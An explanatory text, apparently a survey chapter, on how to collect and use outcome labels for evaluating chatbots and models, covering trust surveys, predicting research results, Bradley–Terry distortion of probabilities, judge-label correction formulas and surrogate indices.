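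Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. All 29 clarity ratings that changed also went down, yet the paper gives a p-value of 0.068 for clarity. That would make sense if the test treated each participant as one observation, since there were only eight.

Some of the drop may come from asking the questions. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she became more critical. The study had no comparison group. A larger study could ask some users for a second rating at a random time rather than after an event, to see how much of the change comes from being asked twice.

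The participants' accounts show why a label should record more than a new score. One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy based on the chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another used a travel plan to choose hotels and sights but changed the schedule and did not rely on the prices. A single "successful" label would not show which parts of that plan worked. If the extension also recorded what the user did and what happened, a team could tell whether a score changed because the user discovered a factual error or because the user's mood changed.

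Following users also raises a privacy problem. The extension keeps the browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the part between the conversation and the email. This protects users, but those who agree to share may differ from those who refuse.

### Results of completed experiments

Research papers contain many outcome labels, because they report how well each method performed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Each pair came from the results of one paper, so the experiments were comparable. The researchers labeled each pair by which idea did better on most of the tests, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three tests.

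A language model extracted the ideas and results from the papers, and it made mistakes, such as sometimes treating a higher score as better on a measure where lower is better. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers. They earned $5 for each pair, lost $3 if another student found an error in their work, and earned $3 for finding someone else's. Over four rounds of cross-checks on 400 random pairs each, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs this way, so perhaps a tenth of those labels are wrong.

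The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these labels and gave it a tool that finds relevant older papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while GPT-4.1 without training scored about 52%. The paper compares this with random guessing, but as in JudgeBench, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better option in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%.

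Predicting results is also hard for experts. On 45 pairs about language models, a majority vote of five researchers was correct on 22 and the trained system on 29. The system was probably better, but 45 pairs are too few to establish the "large margin" that the paper claims. Another test used unpublished ideas from the study in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out the experiments. The system was correct on 21 of 33, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

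Training on bare outcome labels worked better than training on labels with explanations. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning and kept only the explanations that ended in the correct prediction. Training on those gave 48% accuracy, and the researchers suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound. The 2026 forecasting survey gives a related warning that rewarding a model for a single result can teach it to rationalise whatever happened.

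Published results are also selective. Failed ideas often don't appear in papers, and researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the one they compare it with. Wen and colleagues tested for several shortcuts and found that accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, though there was a slight preference for complicated and specialised ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) took its labels from public leaderboards instead, and cautions that the labels may contain the leaderboards' errors.

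A laboratory that records its own experiments can include the failures. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 records of attempted improvements to AI systems, such as changes to a learning rate or to the training data. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 hours per label. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the records in its prompt, without retraining a model on them, and asked it to predict the results of changes it had not seen.

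The researchers measured the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted and actual orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Records from the same project raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 across five projects. Records from other projects helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 in a different set of tests. In one project, the researchers tried 13 language models, and the worst model with records did better than the best model without them.

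The record of an experiment's outcome needs to describe the system the experiment was run on, because a change that helped one system may not help another. One proposed change used a variant of Muon, a training method. Similar changes had mostly helped in other projects, so a simple statistical method that averages the outcomes of the most similar records predicted an improvement. The change made results worse because this project already used Muon as its starting point.

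### How comparisons can distort probabilities

When outcomes are hard to measure, a team may ask only which of two descriptions is closer to what happened. These comparisons can teach a model the wrong probabilities even when they are all correct.

Suppose a parcel arrives on Monday half the time and on Wednesday half the time, but never on Tuesday. Someone who knows the arrival day sees two candidate days and picks the one closer to it. Tuesday beats Monday when the parcel arrives on Wednesday, and beats Wednesday when it arrives on Monday, so it wins half of its comparisons with each. Monday and Wednesday also beat each other half the time.

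The Bradley–Terry method, familiar from reward models, tries to match these win rates. With $p(w)$ as the model's probability for the winner and $p(l)$ as its probability for the loser, the loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{p(w)}{p(w)+p(l)}$$

Since every day wins half its comparisons, the loss is lowest when all three days have the same probability. The model will give Tuesday a one-in-three chance, and more comparisons will only reinforce that estimate.

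The order can be wrong as well. If the true chances are 40% for Monday, 20% for Tuesday and 40% for Wednesday, Tuesday wins 60% of its comparisons with either of the others. The Bradley–Terry method then gives Tuesday 43% and the other days 29% each, so the least likely day ranks first.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, demonstrated the effect in a simulation of a robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. The result of each push depends on friction, a delay in the controls and a small error in the stated distance. The researchers simulated all 80 combinations for each push, so they knew the exact chance of each of 12 possible results. They first trained a small language model to predict these chances accurately, then trained it further on truthful comparisons.

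Before the comparisons, the model gave 0.8% of its probability to results that never occurred for a given push. With 64 comparisons per push, this rose to 39% in one run and 43% in another. The researchers had calculated beforehand that the method would produce about 38%. Some of the results were physically impossible, such as a cube ending up on the table after dropping below it. When the researchers removed these and repeated the training, about 29 percentage points of misplaced probability remained.

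The comparisons themselves contained enough information. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same comparisons with a method that accounts for how the comparer decides. For each comparison, it adds up the model's probabilities for every result that would have led to the observed choice. In the first parcel example, a model trained this way would learn that Tuesday never happens. In the robot simulation, the model put only about 0.5% of the probability on results that never occurred. But the method requires knowing the comparer's exact rule, and a team working with human raters usually doesn't know it.

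The loss depends on how the team uses the probabilities. The robot refused a push if the predicted danger exceeded 23%. After Bradley–Terry training, it wrongly refused about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Raising the limit to between 42% and 46% removed most of the loss, but choosing the new limit required the true outcomes that the comparisons were supposed to replace. Without the impossible results, the average loss was small. The model's most likely result was still usually correct, so a test of its top prediction would not have revealed the problem.

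The experiment covers one small model and one simulation, but the parcel arithmetic does not depend on either. It requires at least three possible results. With only two, such as "the fault returned" and "it did not", the closer description is always the true one, so the win rate equals the probability. A team that can record the event itself should do that instead of reducing it to a comparison.

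### Combining a few outcomes with many approvals

Outcomes are often too expensive to collect for every item. Suppose the internet provider has 20,000 conversations, and customers marked 80% of them as helpful. A technician needs 20 minutes to read a line's records and decide whether the same fault returned, so the provider has technicians check a random sample of 400 conversations.

| | Fault gone | Fault returned | Total |
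|---|---|---|---|
| Marked helpful | 220 | 92 | 312 |
| Marked not helpful | 20 | 68 | 88 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The sample gives a success rate of 60%. But customers marked only 78% of the sampled conversations as helpful, compared with 80% of all conversations, so the sample seems to contain slightly too many bad ones. The provider can correct for this. Write $Y$ for the outcome and $S$ for the customer's verdict, each 1 or 0, with a bar for an average:

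$$\hat\mu=\bar Y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,\big(\bar S_{\text{all}}-\bar S_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

In a random sample, the difference in brackets is zero on average, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the correction introduces no bias. This is true even if customers are badly wrong about whether their problem is solved. The best $\lambda$ is the one that reduces random error the most. With $n$ outcomes and a much larger number of verdicts, the variance of the estimate is roughly

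$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S)\big]$$

This is smallest when $\lambda=\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. The covariance is the share of conversations with both a good outcome and a good verdict, minus what that share would be if the two were unrelated: $0.55-0.78\times0.60=0.082$. The variance of the verdicts is $0.78\times0.22=0.172$. So $\lambda$ is about 0.48, and the corrected estimate is

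$$0.60+0.48\times(0.80-0.78)\approx0.61$$

The provider should report a success rate of 61%, far below the 80% that the customers' verdicts suggest.

The correction saves little work. At the best $\lambda$, it multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes and verdicts. Here $\rho$ is about 0.40, so the 400 outcomes give the precision of at most $400/(1-0.40^2)$ uncorrected outcomes, or about 478 with unrounded figures. Asking millions more customers would not raise this limit. With $\lambda=1$, which gives the verdicts full weight, the estimate would be slightly less precise than one based on the outcomes alone.

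Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how far this approach can go when a language-model judge supplies the cheap labels. They proved that no unbiased method can get more from the cheap labels than this one, given yes-or-no scores, a random sample and no further information about the items. They then proved that the gain is at most a doubling of the outcome labels if

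$$0.5\le\text{agreement}\le\text{success rate}$$

Agreement is the share of items for which the proxy label matches the outcome. A judge can be weaker than the model it evaluates. For example, if a chatbot fails on 5% of tasks and the judge is wrong about 6%, the judge makes more mistakes than there are failures to find, so it cannot be a very good guide to which tasks failed.

The condition does not hold for the internet provider, because its customers' verdicts match the outcome in 72% of conversations and the success rate is 60%, so the theorem doesn't cap the gain at a doubling. The gain is still only about a fifth, because the correlation is low.

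High agreement does not guarantee a useful label either. Suppose 90% of answers succeed and a judge approves a random 90% of them. The judge agrees with the outcome 82% of the time, but the correlation is zero, so its labels don't help predict which answers succeed. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no scores, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model.

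Using cheap labels without correction is riskier, especially for comparing models. A judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further information, the team could trust the ranking only if the two models' scores differed by more than 30 points.

The formula estimates an average and does not supply a correct label for each conversation. But a team can replace the success rate in the formula with a judge's loss to estimate how well the judge would do when measured against outcomes. This is more useful for choosing between a few finished judges than for training a flexible one, which could fit the random errors in the 400 outcomes.

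### Outcomes that take years

Sometimes the outcome arrives too late for a team to use. The internet provider may care most about whether customers stay for a year, but want to choose between two chatbots next month. A *surrogate index*, which Athey and others developed, predicts the late outcome from several early ones. The provider would use old records to learn how repeat faults, complaints and similar measures relate to staying for a year. It would then run an experiment with the new chatbot, use these early measures to predict each customer's chance of staying, and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

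Suppose that in the old records 90% of customers stay if the fault is gone after two weeks, and 70% stay if it returns. The fault returns for 40% of customers who use the old chatbot and 30% of those who use the new one. The index predicts that 82% of customers will stay with the old chatbot and 84% with the new one, a gain of two percentage points.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such a calculation. One is that nothing unrecorded influences both who gets the new chatbot and the outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Another is that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the old records and in the new experiment.

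The third assumption, known as surrogacy, is the hardest to defend. It requires that, among customers with the same early outcomes and recorded features, which chatbot they used doesn't help predict whether they will stay. Suppose the new chatbot stops faults from returning by telling customers to switch to a slower connection. The two-week figures improve, but some customers later leave because films keep stopping. If this drives away an extra 5% of all customers, the index still predicts a gain of two points when the true effect is a loss of three.

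More early measures, such as connection speed, would make the assumption more plausible. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even when a change affects the late outcome only through the early ones. If customers in newer buildings have fewer faults and also stay longer for other reasons, part of the 20-point difference in the old records is not caused by faults. The index would then overstate the benefit of preventing a fault. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early measure but harms the late outcome.

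*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with the revenue that a company actually received over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the average effect. Using revenue from the first one to six months directly to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. An early measure can therefore be a poor target by itself but still help predict the later outcome.

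Companies do not always make that prediction. Participants in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, also used "surrogate index" loosely for any short-run effect that they interpreted as a long-run one. The simplest version multiplies the effect after a typical experiment, perhaps seven days long, by a conversion factor. The internet provider would have to assume that it can work out the effect on cancellations after a year from the effect in the first week.

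Training a chatbot to raise its surrogate index makes the third assumption less likely to hold, because the chatbot may learn to improve the early measures in ways that did not occur in the old records. The provider can check by keeping a random group of customers on the old chatbot for the full year and comparing what share of each group stays.
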